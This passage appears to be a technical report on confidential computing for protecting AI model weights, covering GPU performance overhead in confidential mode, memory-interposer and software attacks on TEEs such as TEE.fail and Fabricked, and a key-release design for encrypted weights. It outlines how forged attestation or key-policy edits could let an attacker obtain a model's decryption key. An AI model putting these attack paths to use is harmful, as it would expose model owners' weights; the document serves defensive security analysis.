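4.51 ms + 0.012 ms = 4.522 ms,

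or about 0.3% longer. vLLM already uses CUDA graphs, but it breaks them at every attention layer, which leaves many separate submissions.

The measured step took 6.79 milliseconds, close to the prediction. The paper equates the added delay of 2.28 milliseconds with exactly 185 submissions, though at 12 microseconds each it would be 190. That difference is trivial, but two other discrepancies make the model less certain. First, in the test program, which imitated a decoding step with about 181 submissions, confidential mode added 3,714 microseconds without graphs. At 12 microseconds each, the submissions account for only 2,172 of them. Second, the paper attributes the whole vLLM delay to submissions, but later gives the same result as an example of the blocked copy from GPU to CPU. Both causes probably contribute, and the match with 185 submissions does not show how much each adds.

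The recommendation to use full graphs is better supported than the exact arithmetic. In the test program, a full graph reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Submissions also take longer when several GPUs work together. With all eight B200s in one protected group, Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch. At that rate, 185 submissions would take 5.7 milliseconds. Verma and Drean saw a similar increase on B300s but not on Hopper GPUs. They traced most of the time to the setup before encryption rather than the encryption itself, but could not explain why the setup time grows.

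### Commands and NVLink traffic

The study divides the overhead into two parts that add together:

added time per step ≈ (submissions × added cost of each) + (added time for NVLink traffic).

The first part is fixed for a given program. If the server handles more requests per step, each step takes longer but has about the same number of submissions, so the percentage falls. Better software can remove most of it.

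The second part depends on how long the GPUs wait for data from each other. If a step takes 20 milliseconds, including 4 milliseconds of waiting for NVLink, and encryption slows those exchanges from 185 to 156 GB/s, the wait grows to 4.74 milliseconds and the whole step takes 3.7% longer. A larger batch doesn't necessarily help, because it also creates more traffic. Some of the delay disappears if the GPUs can calculate while the data moves.

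The speeds in that example come from the study's test of all-reduce, an operation that adds up values from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the total.

| Transfer between four B200s | Mode off | Mode on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12.0% |
| Read by the GPU's arithmetic units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18.1% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 15.7% |
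| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 12.8% |

The losses here are calculated from the measured speeds. The paper lists a 10% loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all (in which each GPU sends different data to every other GPU) and repeats that figure in the text, but its own bandwidth measurements do not support it. Using 10% would underestimate the all-reduce loss by about a third.

Small messages suffer more than large ones. The median time for a short write to another GPU rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

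Asad and Grunseid attribute the second part to NVLink encryption and call it a hardware floor, but Verma and Drean's comparison with Hopper casts doubt on that. On eight B300s with encrypted NVLink, confidential mode added 10–15 microseconds to each exchange of up to 1 MB. On eight H200s, whose NVLink traffic is plaintext, it still added 9–13 microseconds. Large transfers kept 89% of their speed on the B300s and 94% on the H200s. Encryption may account for some of the lost bandwidth, but most of the fixed delay has another cause. Verma and Drean suspect this delay comes from work done in NVIDIA's closed firmware, which NVIDIA could in principle improve.

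Confidential mode also disables multicast on Blackwell, a feature that lets an NVSwitch do part of an all-reduce. Blackwell's switches are outside the trusted area and receive only ciphertext, so they cannot add the values. The GPUs have to do the additions and send more data. Verma and Drean give this as one reason why Blackwell loses more performance than Hopper, where the switches are trusted. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the driver's multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode too, so the lack of multicast may not explain the difference.

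### Splitting by layer or by expert

The amount of this traffic depends on how the developer divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices within each layer across GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result, and none can continue until an all-reduce has added the partial results together. Each layer needs one all-reduce after its attention part and another after its feed-forward part, so a model with 60 layers would need about 120 for every step.

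Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, or experts. Each GPU holds some complete experts, and the server sends a token's data only to the GPUs with the experts that token needs. If every GPU has its own copy of the attention weights and handles different requests, attention needs no all-reduce. Sending token data to the experts still creates traffic between GPUs, and the slower short writes affect it.

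Asad and Grunseid tested both arrangements with 32 requests and 256-token answers.

| Prompt length, tokens | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across two GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

Longer prompts add encrypted attention traffic for MiniMax, but for Qwen they add only computation, so the fixed overhead matters less. The difference in parallelism may not explain the whole gap, because the tests also used different models and different numbers of GPUs (four for MiniMax and eight for Qwen). The loss also doesn't always grow with prompt length. When the researchers turned on SGLang's normal optimisations and asked for 2,048-token answers, MiniMax had no measurable loss with 32,000-token prompts, even with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs.

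Splitting a model across more GPUs also raises the overhead in Verma and Drean's tests. They ran Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, with standard vLLM on B300s. With a single request, confidential mode kept 59% of normal throughput on four GPUs but only 46% on eight. With 128 requests, it kept 73% on four and 68% on eight. They recommend running two four-GPU copies of a model instead of one eight-GPU copy, if the model fits on four GPUs.

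### Training

Training uses NVLink heavily because the GPUs must combine their results in each step. Asad and Grunseid report a performance loss of 10–13% for training on eight B200s. Verma and Drean measured losses of 18–32% on other models and software.

| Test | Model and method | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, 8 B200s | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 11.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 8 B200s | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 19.4% |
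| Asad and Grunseid, 8 B200s | Mixture of experts, 43 billion parameters | 10.0% |
| Verma and Drean, 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21.0% |
| Verma and Drean, 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 29.7% |
| Verma and Drean, 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18.0% |
| Verma and Drean, 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32.3% |

The headline figure of 10–13% excludes the 8-bit run, whose steps took 24% longer (18.0 seconds instead of 14.5). Eight-bit arithmetic shortens the calculations but not the communication, so the added delay takes up more of each step. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, also slows down more because it reduces the GPU's work but still needs much of the same coordination.

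Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But the H200s, which did not encrypt NVLink, slowed about as much as the B300s, though on a different model. Launching kernels and moving data through the staging buffer probably contribute as well.

### Measurements from Tinfoil and NVIDIA

Tinfoil and NVIDIA have published the other two sets of multi-GPU Blackwell results. These can be used to check Confidential.ai's measurements, but both companies also have a commercial interest in confidential computing.

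Verma and Drean found much larger losses with standard software. With Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, vLLM's time between tokens rose by 118% for one request with a short prompt and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts. Running without CUDA graphs added another 25–35 percentage points. The increase was as low as about 1% with TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA has adapted for confidential mode. These were generally single runs, so small differences are unreliable, but the gap between standard and adapted software agrees with Confidential.ai's finding.

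Confidential computing makes some optimisations less useful, including speculative decoding, in which a server predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together. This adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. On a single Blackwell GPU, speculative decoding roughly tripled the overhead, from 21–26% to about 70%. For a busy server with standard software, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a performance loss of 25–30% on Blackwell and about 14% on Hopper.

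NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with patched SGLang. With 4 to 256 concurrent requests, throughput fell by 2.0–7.5% for 1,024-token prompts and 1.0–3.6% for 8,192-token prompts. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen results show a loss of 2% or less. The post lists time to first token as a metric NVIDIA collected but gives no figures for it. That omission matters because Asad and Grunseid found that processing the prompt causes most of the NVLink overhead.

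For a large model on patched software, 1–8% is therefore a better estimate of the loss than 1–3%, except when answers are short. On standard software, the loss is likely to be several times as large. Memory is less of a concern because confidential mode reserves a fixed 700 MB of each B200's 183 GB.

### Loading 140 GB of weights

The server also has to copy the weights to the GPUs at startup. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight. Asad and Grunseid give two speeds for encrypted copying, 3.5 GB/s in one part of the paper and about 10 GB/s in another, and do not explain the difference. The unprotected speed is 51.6 GB/s.

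| Speed | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 GB/s, encrypted | 140 ÷ 3.5 | 40 seconds |
| 10 GB/s, encrypted | 140 ÷ 10 | 14 seconds |
| 51.6 GB/s, unprotected | 140 ÷ 51.6 | 2.7 seconds |

The type of CPU memory may explain the two speeds. Verma and Drean measured 4–11 GB/s from pinned memory in confidential mode and 15.0 GB/s from ordinary memory, although pinned memory is usually faster. At 15 GB/s, the copy would take 9.3 seconds.

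Adding CPU threads does not speed up the copy, because each GPU's secure session uses about one CPU core at a time. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB/s with one thread and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. But each GPU has its own session, so if eight GPUs each loaded an eighth of the model at 10 GB/s, the copy would take 1.75 seconds, provided the disks and CPU could supply the data fast enough.

Even 40 seconds is little time for a server that then runs for days, though it matters more to operators who restart servers often or add them quickly when demand rises. Total startup time also includes attestation and starting the confidential VM, neither of which the study measured. In the earlier single-GPU tests, attestation took a few seconds at most.

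### Traffic between servers

Eight B200s together have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, so a model with several trillion weights may not fit. Training a frontier model takes far more than eight GPUs. When the work is spread over several servers, data has to cross the network between them, which NVLink encryption within a server does not protect.

Servers without confidential mode usually rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this because the card is outside the trusted area. Data sent from one GPU to another over the network has to go from the first GPU to its VM, across the network to the second VM, and then to the second GPU. The copy engines encrypt the data between each GPU and its VM, but software in the VMs has to encrypt it separately for the network.

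Each transfer therefore goes through the slow staging buffer twice. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown, but they note that it complicates a common arrangement in which some servers process prompts and others generate the answers. The first group has to send each request's KV cache to the second, usually over RDMA. Training across servers would face the same obstacle, so the 10–13% figure for one server can't be applied to a large training run.

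TDISP could restore the direct route if both the GPU and the network card supported it, because both could then join the VM's trusted area. Vera Rubin reduces the need for network traffic by protecting 72 GPUs together. For traffic beyond the rack, Converge Digest reports that Vera Rubin's BlueField-4 network processors and their software support encrypted communications. If those processors do the encryption, they handle the data in plaintext first, so a model owner would have to attest them as well as the CPUs and GPUs.

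## The TEE.fail attack and the limits of physical protection

An H100 in confidential mode relies on a confidential VM, whose memory sits in modules plugged into the server's motherboard. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC published TEE.fail, an attack that records the traffic between those modules and the CPU. The attack does not tamper with the GPU, but it undermines trust in its attestation.

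### What the researchers recovered

Chuang and colleagues built an interposer, a circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and copies the signals to a recording instrument. Using second-hand parts and hobbyist tools, they spent less than $1,000 on a setup that earlier work had estimated at about $170,000. They describe their attack as the first of its kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

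The team tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. On the Intel system, they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. The machine had Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate", so the attack did not depend on missing updates. On the AMD system, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. Zen 5 can hide a VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a probe on the memory wiring can still read it.

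Unmitigated Risk states that TEE.fail also took AMD's attestation keys. The team's own summary reports only the OpenSSL keys on AMD.

The attacker needs both control of the host's operating system and access to the memory slots. An intruder with an interposer would therefore need an administrator's help, but the operator already has both kinds of access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

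### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory with a form of AES that takes three inputs: a secret key K, a physical address a, and a 16-byte block of data P. The memory module stores

C = E(K, a, P).

Because nothing in this formula changes over time, a program that writes the same data to the same address twice under one key sends the same ciphertext to the memory module both times. The encrypted link between the VM and the GPU avoids this repetition with a counter that advances after every message.

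In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) calls this kind of encryption a codebook. An attacker who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to data. The dictionary's usefulness depends on how many values a block can take. If the attacker knows 15 of a block's 16 bytes, the last one has only 2^8 = 256 possible values. If all 16 bytes are unpredictable, the block has 2^128 possible values, about 3 × 10^38, and a ciphertext will almost never repeat by chance.

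Although a private key is unpredictable, an attacker can recover it from the way a program uses it. To sign a message, the program repeatedly picks values from a small table, and the key's bits determine which ones. The attacker matches ciphertexts to learn which values the program picked, then works out the bits from them. Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key, which protects against timing attacks but not against this one.

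Weights are harder to recover this way because a 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, so it has far more possible values than a small table holds. The keys are therefore the easier target, and a key can unlock the whole model. Direct extraction may still be possible in some systems. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that took model weights through a ciphertext leak.

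### From a signing key to the weights

With the PCK, the team could certify their own signing keys and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report without a TEE. A verifier would see a valid Intel signature and whatever software measurements the attacker chose.

NVIDIA's report does not identify the VM that the GPU serves, so the researchers could use a genuine report from a different computer instead of forging one. They demonstrated the deception on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a chat interface for a language model.

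The team did not demonstrate the further step needed to steal weights. An attacker could put its own public key in the forged CPU report. The reports would pass the owner's key server's checks for approved VM software, an H100 in confidential mode and valid signatures. The server would then encrypt the weights' key with the attacker's public key, so the attacker could decrypt it. The attacker would also need the encrypted weights, but an operator usually has those in its own storage.

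If the model's owner accepts any genuine Intel CPU, a key stolen from any vulnerable server is enough, even if that server was never meant to run the model. The attacker could extract the key at home and use it months later.

Protecting Intel's attestation keys better would not solve the problem by itself. The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes share a master key inside SGX. They extracted one node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking Intel's signing software. A confidential VM that receives the key to a model's weights also depends on a private key in its memory. The OpenSSL result on AMD suggests that an interposer could expose that key too, although the team did not try this on a GPU server.

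### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers had published two related attacks a few weeks earlier. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used a passive interposer to extract an SGX attestation key from a server with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the device cost less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics. The attack took under 45 minutes, according to the Ritual employee's post.

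Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, using hardware that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Its interposer redirects memory traffic instead of only recording it, so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can then use one address to reach data that a protected program stored through the other. The researchers broke both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

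The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaches confidentiality, whereas Battering RAM mostly breaches integrity. A model owner needs protection against both, because an attacker who can alter the program that handles the weights can make it leak them.

TEE.fail matters more than either earlier attack for H100 servers with Intel CPUs. In its October 2025 announcement, Intel described the earlier attacks on SGX as specific to third-generation Xeons with DDR4. It said TEE.fail extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, which include the processors that run TDX.

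### Attacks that need only software

Some later attacks need no physical access, so an intruder who controls the host could carry them out remotely. Tom's Hardware describes one called Fabricked, which researchers confirmed on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. A malicious host prevents the processor from setting up the page-ownership table, but SEV-SNP still reports that it started correctly. The host can then read and change the VM's memory.

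The researchers used Fabricked to turn on debug mode after a VM had passed attestation and to forge attestation reports. Debug mode would let the host read the weights, or the GPU's session keys, from the VM's memory. A forged report could lead the owner to release the decryption key to a malicious VM. Unlike TEE.fail, this flaw has a firmware fix, so an owner can require the updated firmware before releasing the key.

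That remedy assumes a chip's reported version is trustworthy. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. Anyone with that seed could derive the keys for newer firmware versions, so a chip running old firmware could sign as if it were up to date.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) describes an attack on TDX in which software on the host observes which parts of memory the VM uses, without reading any encrypted memory. When a language model receives a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table. Different words lead to different places in the table, so the host can reconstruct the prompt. GPU protections don't help because this happens on the CPU before the GPU starts work. The attack worked on all three Xeon processors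 tested.

TDXRay threatens prompts more directly than weights, because a program normally copies weights in the same order whatever their values. It could still threaten badly written encryption software. The team recovered a key from a table-based version of AES that researchers commonly use to test such attacks. They also built a tokenizer whose access pattern is the same for every prompt. It covers Llama 3.2's 128,000-token vocabulary, and they found its effect on speed acceptable.

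| Attack | Protection attacked | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Physical, plus control of the host | Intel attestation keys; OpenSSL keys in an AMD VM |
| WireTap | SGX | Physical | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | Physical | Protected data |
| Fabricked | SEV-SNP | Host software | VM memory; forged reports |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | SEV-SNP | Software | Root seed of the signing key |
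| TDXRay | TDX | Host software | Prompts; a key from test software |

### Attacks on the GPU itself

There is much less evidence against the GPU. *PAGE404* (2026) tested NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU and can move data automatically between their memories. The researchers divided the GPU between two tenants using Multi-Instance GPU, a feature meant to isolate them. By watching how the hardware moved data, one tenant could identify with 94% accuracy which of ten programs the other was running. Two cooperating programs on opposite sides of the partition could also exchange 8,500 bits per second, with an error rate of 1.5%.

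NVIDIA acknowledged the findings. The attack identified programs but did not extract weights. The spy also had to share the machine with the victim, and a model owner can prevent this sharing by requiring a whole GPU server for its own VM. Vera Rubin also connects its CPUs and GPUs directly, which might create similar leaks, but that is conjecture.

Other researchers have attacked older or different NVIDIA GPUs by measuring electromagnetic signals and cache use, or by injecting code. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks typically assume the attacker and victim share direct access to the GPU. These attacks would become critical if someone first broke into the confidential VM. When Gu and colleagues tested the H100, they found leaks of timing and control information but did not demonstrate a firmware takeover.

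Memory-disturbance attacks, usually called Rowhammer, access some rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. Researchers have not shown that this works on the H100. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports changed bits on a workstation GPU but none on the A100, the H100's predecessor, which also uses HBM. *GPUThor* (2026) defeats error correction, but on workstation GPUs that use a different type of memory than the H100.

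### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

Intel had suggested broader protection elsewhere. Kodalapura, writing on Intel's website, lists "memory probing" and swapping memory modules among the simple physical attacks that TDX is meant to resist. A TDX white paper from Intel also mentions limited defence against active attacks on memory connections. The company's technical paper on memory protection, first released in November 2025, is more precise:

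| Property | Against software attacks | Against physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No, or partial with an optional integrity mode |
| Protection from replay | Yes | No |

"Partial" confidentiality means that the encryption protects data from someone who sees the ciphertext only once, for example by stealing a memory module, but does not protect changing data from someone who observes the ciphertext over time.

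NVIDIA's documents conflict on whether physical attacks are in scope. Its white paper counts attacks that use recording devices in the server's memory slots as in scope, but Intel or AMD technology encrypts that memory, and both companies exclude such attacks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers secret models on other companies' machines, excludes side-channel and physical attacks.

The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts a large cloud provider but worries about intruders or a rogue remote administrator. The provider's data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks. An employee would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running service and leave without raising suspicion. The forum post calls such an attack "loud" because several people would probably know about it.

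Physical protection is much weaker for model weights on hardware that a customer controls. Under NVIDIA's threat model, the platform operator should not have access to unencrypted weights, keys or memory. If the customer is the operator, it has administrator rights, employs the guards and can open the server at any time. Chuang and colleagues identify the same problem in many uses of TEEs, where vendors rely on the operator for physical security but users adopt the technology to avoid trusting the operator.

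In December 2025, AMD released a firmware update against another attack that needs physical access, even though the attack falls outside its threat model. The attack could let someone run their own code on the processor that manages SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the update as an additional layer of defence. Firmware can fix that flaw, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change its memory encryption.

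### Countermeasures and their costs

A model's owner can require servers to have alarms on their cases and to stay in guarded rooms with cameras. These measures cost money for as long as the model runs and limit where the owner can deploy it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) proposes having an outside party certify the location and adding sensors that detect intrusion. The owner must then trust the certifier and whoever responds to the alarm.

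A remote owner also needs proof that its VM is running at the approved site. To help provide it, the company that manages the hardware can sign a statement about each CPU's unique identifier. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines such a statement for Intel systems. A post on Intel's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel), announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers.

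*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a similar certificate that works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors, though the Arm version was tested only in an emulator because no production hardware was available. Checking the certificate on a TDX machine added about 5.2 milliseconds to attestation. The check should work even if someone has stolen an attestation key, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the CPU it came from. The thief can pose as that CPU but not as one on the owner's list. Sakurai works at Acompany, which publishes the tool.

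Sakurai compares this design with several alternatives, which have different costs:

| Measure | How it identifies the machine's location or owner | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A key issued for a particular cloud provider signs the report | AMD processors only, and meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's POE | The hardware's owner signs the CPU's identifier | Intel processors only |
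| TEE Anchor | An organisation issues a certificate for each CPU | The verifier must trust that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A TPM certified by the cloud provider vouches for the VM's location | About 300–550 ms per TPM report, plus the TPM's own flaws |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Independent members record each CPU's location | Witnesses or other costly checks, and a majority vote |

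According to the Ritual employee's post, Azure signs evidence that a confidential VM runs on its hardware, though customers cannot fully verify Microsoft's software underneath. When the post appeared, Google did not provide a comparable signature for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP VMs. The writer could start Google's published firmware on a home server and get a TDX report that looked the same as one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a solution.

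Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot reach machines managed by the organisation that signs the certificates. If that organisation is a customer who is also the suspected thief, its signature confirms only that the suspected thief has the server. The model owner could inspect and seal the servers, then issue the certificates itself, but it would still need a reliable way to learn that someone had broken a seal.

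Revoking a stolen key is cheaper, but someone has to discover the theft first. Sakurai notes that revocation by the chip maker can take time, so an organisation that keeps its own list of revoked keys can act faster. Revocation stops later key releases to anyone using the stolen key, but the attacker could extract another from a different server.

The previous owner of a second-hand CPU might also have copied its key before selling it. Elod asked how to handle this on Intel's forum, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, but the post had no reply. Resetting the CPU's SGX identity at installation partly solves this problem. According to the Ritual employee's post, the reset gives the platform a new identifier and invalidates ownership statements tied to the old one. The new owner would have to do the reset in a trusted location and then accept only the new identifier.

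The lasting remedy is memory encryption that produces different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data. Intel's older SGX for personal computers worked this way, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel later adopted simpler encryption, which lacks this property, to support up to 1 TB. A server that loads 140 GB of weights would exceed the old limit, so chip makers would need a design that extends the stronger protection to much more memory.

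Intel's optional integrity mode does not solve this, because identical data still produces identical ciphertext. The mode detects tampering by storing a short check value with each 64 bytes of memory. These values take up space that would otherwise help correct memory errors, so the server is less able to recover from faults.

Software can hide its most sensitive data by mixing in new random values on every write. If half of each 16-byte block is random, the same eight bytes of data can produce 2^64 different ciphertexts, but the data takes up twice as much memory. This is practical for a few keys, provided programmers find every place where the software writes them. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory wiring to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

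## Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design for releasing weights to approved software

An attacker usually forges an attestation report to get what it unlocks, in this case the key to a model owner's weights. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, explains how the owner should release that key, who should hold it, and what can go wrong even if the hardware works as promised.

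The white paper is a design and a risk analysis, not a description of a system that either company runs. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, presented it as expanding on directions that the research organisation RAND had outlined briefly in a report on securing model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite two projects as examples of protecting users' prompts, one on the H100 and one on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, but they give no example that keeps weights secret. The H100 project is the chat prototype by Biderman and colleagues, who released it only to measure delays and warned that the code was unaudited.

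The design has three parts: a procedure for encrypting the weights, a program (called the "loader" here) that decrypts and runs them inside a TEE, and an environment for building the loader.

### Encrypting the weights

After training, the owner encrypts the model's weights and architecture and puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage, such as a cloud provider's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that nobody can decrypt it without the key, so the storage can have weaker security than the TEE.

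The common method is envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key (KEK) encrypts, or wraps, the DEK:

encrypted weights = Enc(DEK, weights)

wrapped key = Enc(KEK, DEK).

The owner can store the encrypted weights and the encrypted DEK together, because neither can be decrypted without the KEK. The KEK stays in a key management system, or key service, which only has to process the short DEK. The loader decrypts the hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

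A good key service never gives out the KEK, so no one can copy it. The service accepts only a few kinds of request, such as "decrypt", and checks each one against a policy. Access to the weights then depends on the policy rather than on who knows the key, so a thief who could change the policy would gain as much as one who had stolen the key.

Model weights are also unusually large for one key to protect. Dworkin's specification for AES-GCM limits a single message to 2^39 − 256 bits, about 68.7 GB, so an owner would have to encrypt a 140 GB model as at least three messages. Ciphers also limit the total data one key can safely encrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an owner could exceed such a limit by using one key for many models or by encrypting the same weights repeatedly. Regardless of the limit, they advise against protecting too many copies with one key, since a compromise of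 that key would expose them all.

### The loader

The operator's server runs programs both inside and outside the TEE. The operator owns the programs outside, which start the loader and carry its traffic to and from storage, the key service and users. The loader can communicate outside the TEE only through a predefined tunnel to these programs.

The operator can read the loader's code, so the owner keeps keys and the model's details out of it. The loader reads the architecture and weights from the encrypted file. The same loader can therefore run many models, and the owner seldom needs to change it. This saves work because every new version of the loader has a new measurement and needs a new review.

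The loader must be able to decrypt the weights, and it could send them out through the tunnel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require that it use the weights only as needed to run the model. Attestation cannot enforce this rule, so people have to verify beforehand that the loader follows it.

The white paper describes several ways to bring a GPU or other accelerator inside the protected area. In the tightest arrangement, the accelerator obtains the key itself and the CPU only forwards ciphertext, so the software on the CPU needs no TEE. With the H100, by contrast, the confidential VM has to decrypt the weights first, so the loader runs there. The white paper also considers attaching an accelerator with no protections of its own to the CPU's TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this option "not airtight" because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

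### Key release, message by message

After the loader starts in a confidential VM and copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped key, the exchange with the key service goes as follows.

1. The loader creates a new pair of keys for this session. The private key never leaves the TEE.
2. The loader opens a TLS connection to the key service, through the operator's programs.
3. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the loader's measurements and the new public key. The loader sends this document and the wrapped key to the key service.
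4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its policy. If either check fails, it stops there.
5. The key service unwraps the DEK with the KEK, encrypts the DEK with the loader's public key, and returns the result.
6. The loader recovers the DEK with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The signed public key makes the exchange safe even though the operator carries every message. Swapping in a different public key would invalidate the hardware's signature. If the operator got past TLS and copied the reply, they would have only Enc(public key, DEK), which nobody can decrypt without the private key in the TEE.

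The steps in the white paper do not include a nonce. If an operator replayed an old attestation document, the key service would encrypt the DEK for the old loader, and the operator could not decrypt the reply unless that loader's private key had leaked. A nonce would let the key service reject replayed documents with almost no overhead. On an H100, the key service would also need the GPU's report and evidence tying it to the VM, as described earlier.

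A similar exchange now exists in c8s, the system for managing applications across confidential machines. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how a developer could use c8s to license a model to a customer. The developer gives the encrypted weights to the customer, and the key and a policy to a key broker, which releases the key only to approved code. Confidential AI sells services built on c8s.

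Confidential AI's engineers ran into a problem that the white paper's outline does not mention. In c8s, one VM hosts many containers (packaged programs), which start after the hardware has measured the VM, so different containers on the same VM produce the same attestation. If the broker relied on the attestation alone, any container could fetch a key meant for another. The engineers therefore had to give each workload its own identity. A container gets no key if its image or startup arguments differ from those expected. An owner can avoid the problem by putting only a single loader in the measured VM image.

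### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the owner's account | Easiest to set up, and may already support attestation checks | The provider, or a thief with an administrator's account, can change the policy |
| A machine belonging to the owner | Outside the cloud provider's control | The owner has to build it securely, and the loader has to reach it over an external network |
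| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | Difficult to build, and difficult to keep the key through a restart |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option, but the white paper uses an example from Amazon's cloud to show its risk. A thief takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, and identifies which key in Amazon's key service encrypted them. With one edit to that key's policy, the thief gains permission to use the key service to decrypt the weights.

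An attacker who can edit the policy can steal the whole model without touching the TEE, forging a report or breaking a cipher, even if the confidential VM and the H100 work perfectly. So an owner should count everyone who can edit the policy as having access to the weights, whether or not the policy names them. The owner should also count the cloud provider, which has physical and network access to its own key service, even though protecting the weights from the provider may have been the reason for using a TEE.

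If the owner runs the key service on its own machine, it no longer has to trust the cloud provider with that service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor", which is too strong, because an intruder in the owner's network or a dishonest employee could still edit the policy. The owner must also protect the keys, secure the connection and validate attestation documents, work that the cloud provider would otherwise do. The white paper describes validation as a challenging task with security pitfalls. A key service that failed to check one signature properly would release the DEK to a malicious loader.

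When the key service runs inside the TEE, the hardware generates the key there and no administrator ever holds it. The white paper notes that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this option. However, a restart erases the key from memory, and some current TEEs have neither persistent storage nor a confidential source of random numbers that would let them regenerate the same key. An owner can instead keep one TEE permanently running and hold the key in its encrypted memory, but this takes more engineering. In c8s, the key broker runs in its own confidential VM, separate from the one that serves the model.

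Physical attacks weaken the case for running the key service in a TEE, and the white paper appeared four months before TEE.fail. If the TEE is in the operator's building, the most valuable key in the system is there too. Chuang and colleagues obtained a master key from a similar arrangement, in which the nodes of the Secret network shared the key inside SGX. An owner who worries mostly about its own administrators has good reason to put the key service in a TEE, but should keep that TEE on premises it controls. If the operator is the main concern, the owner gains more from keeping the key service off the operator's hardware.

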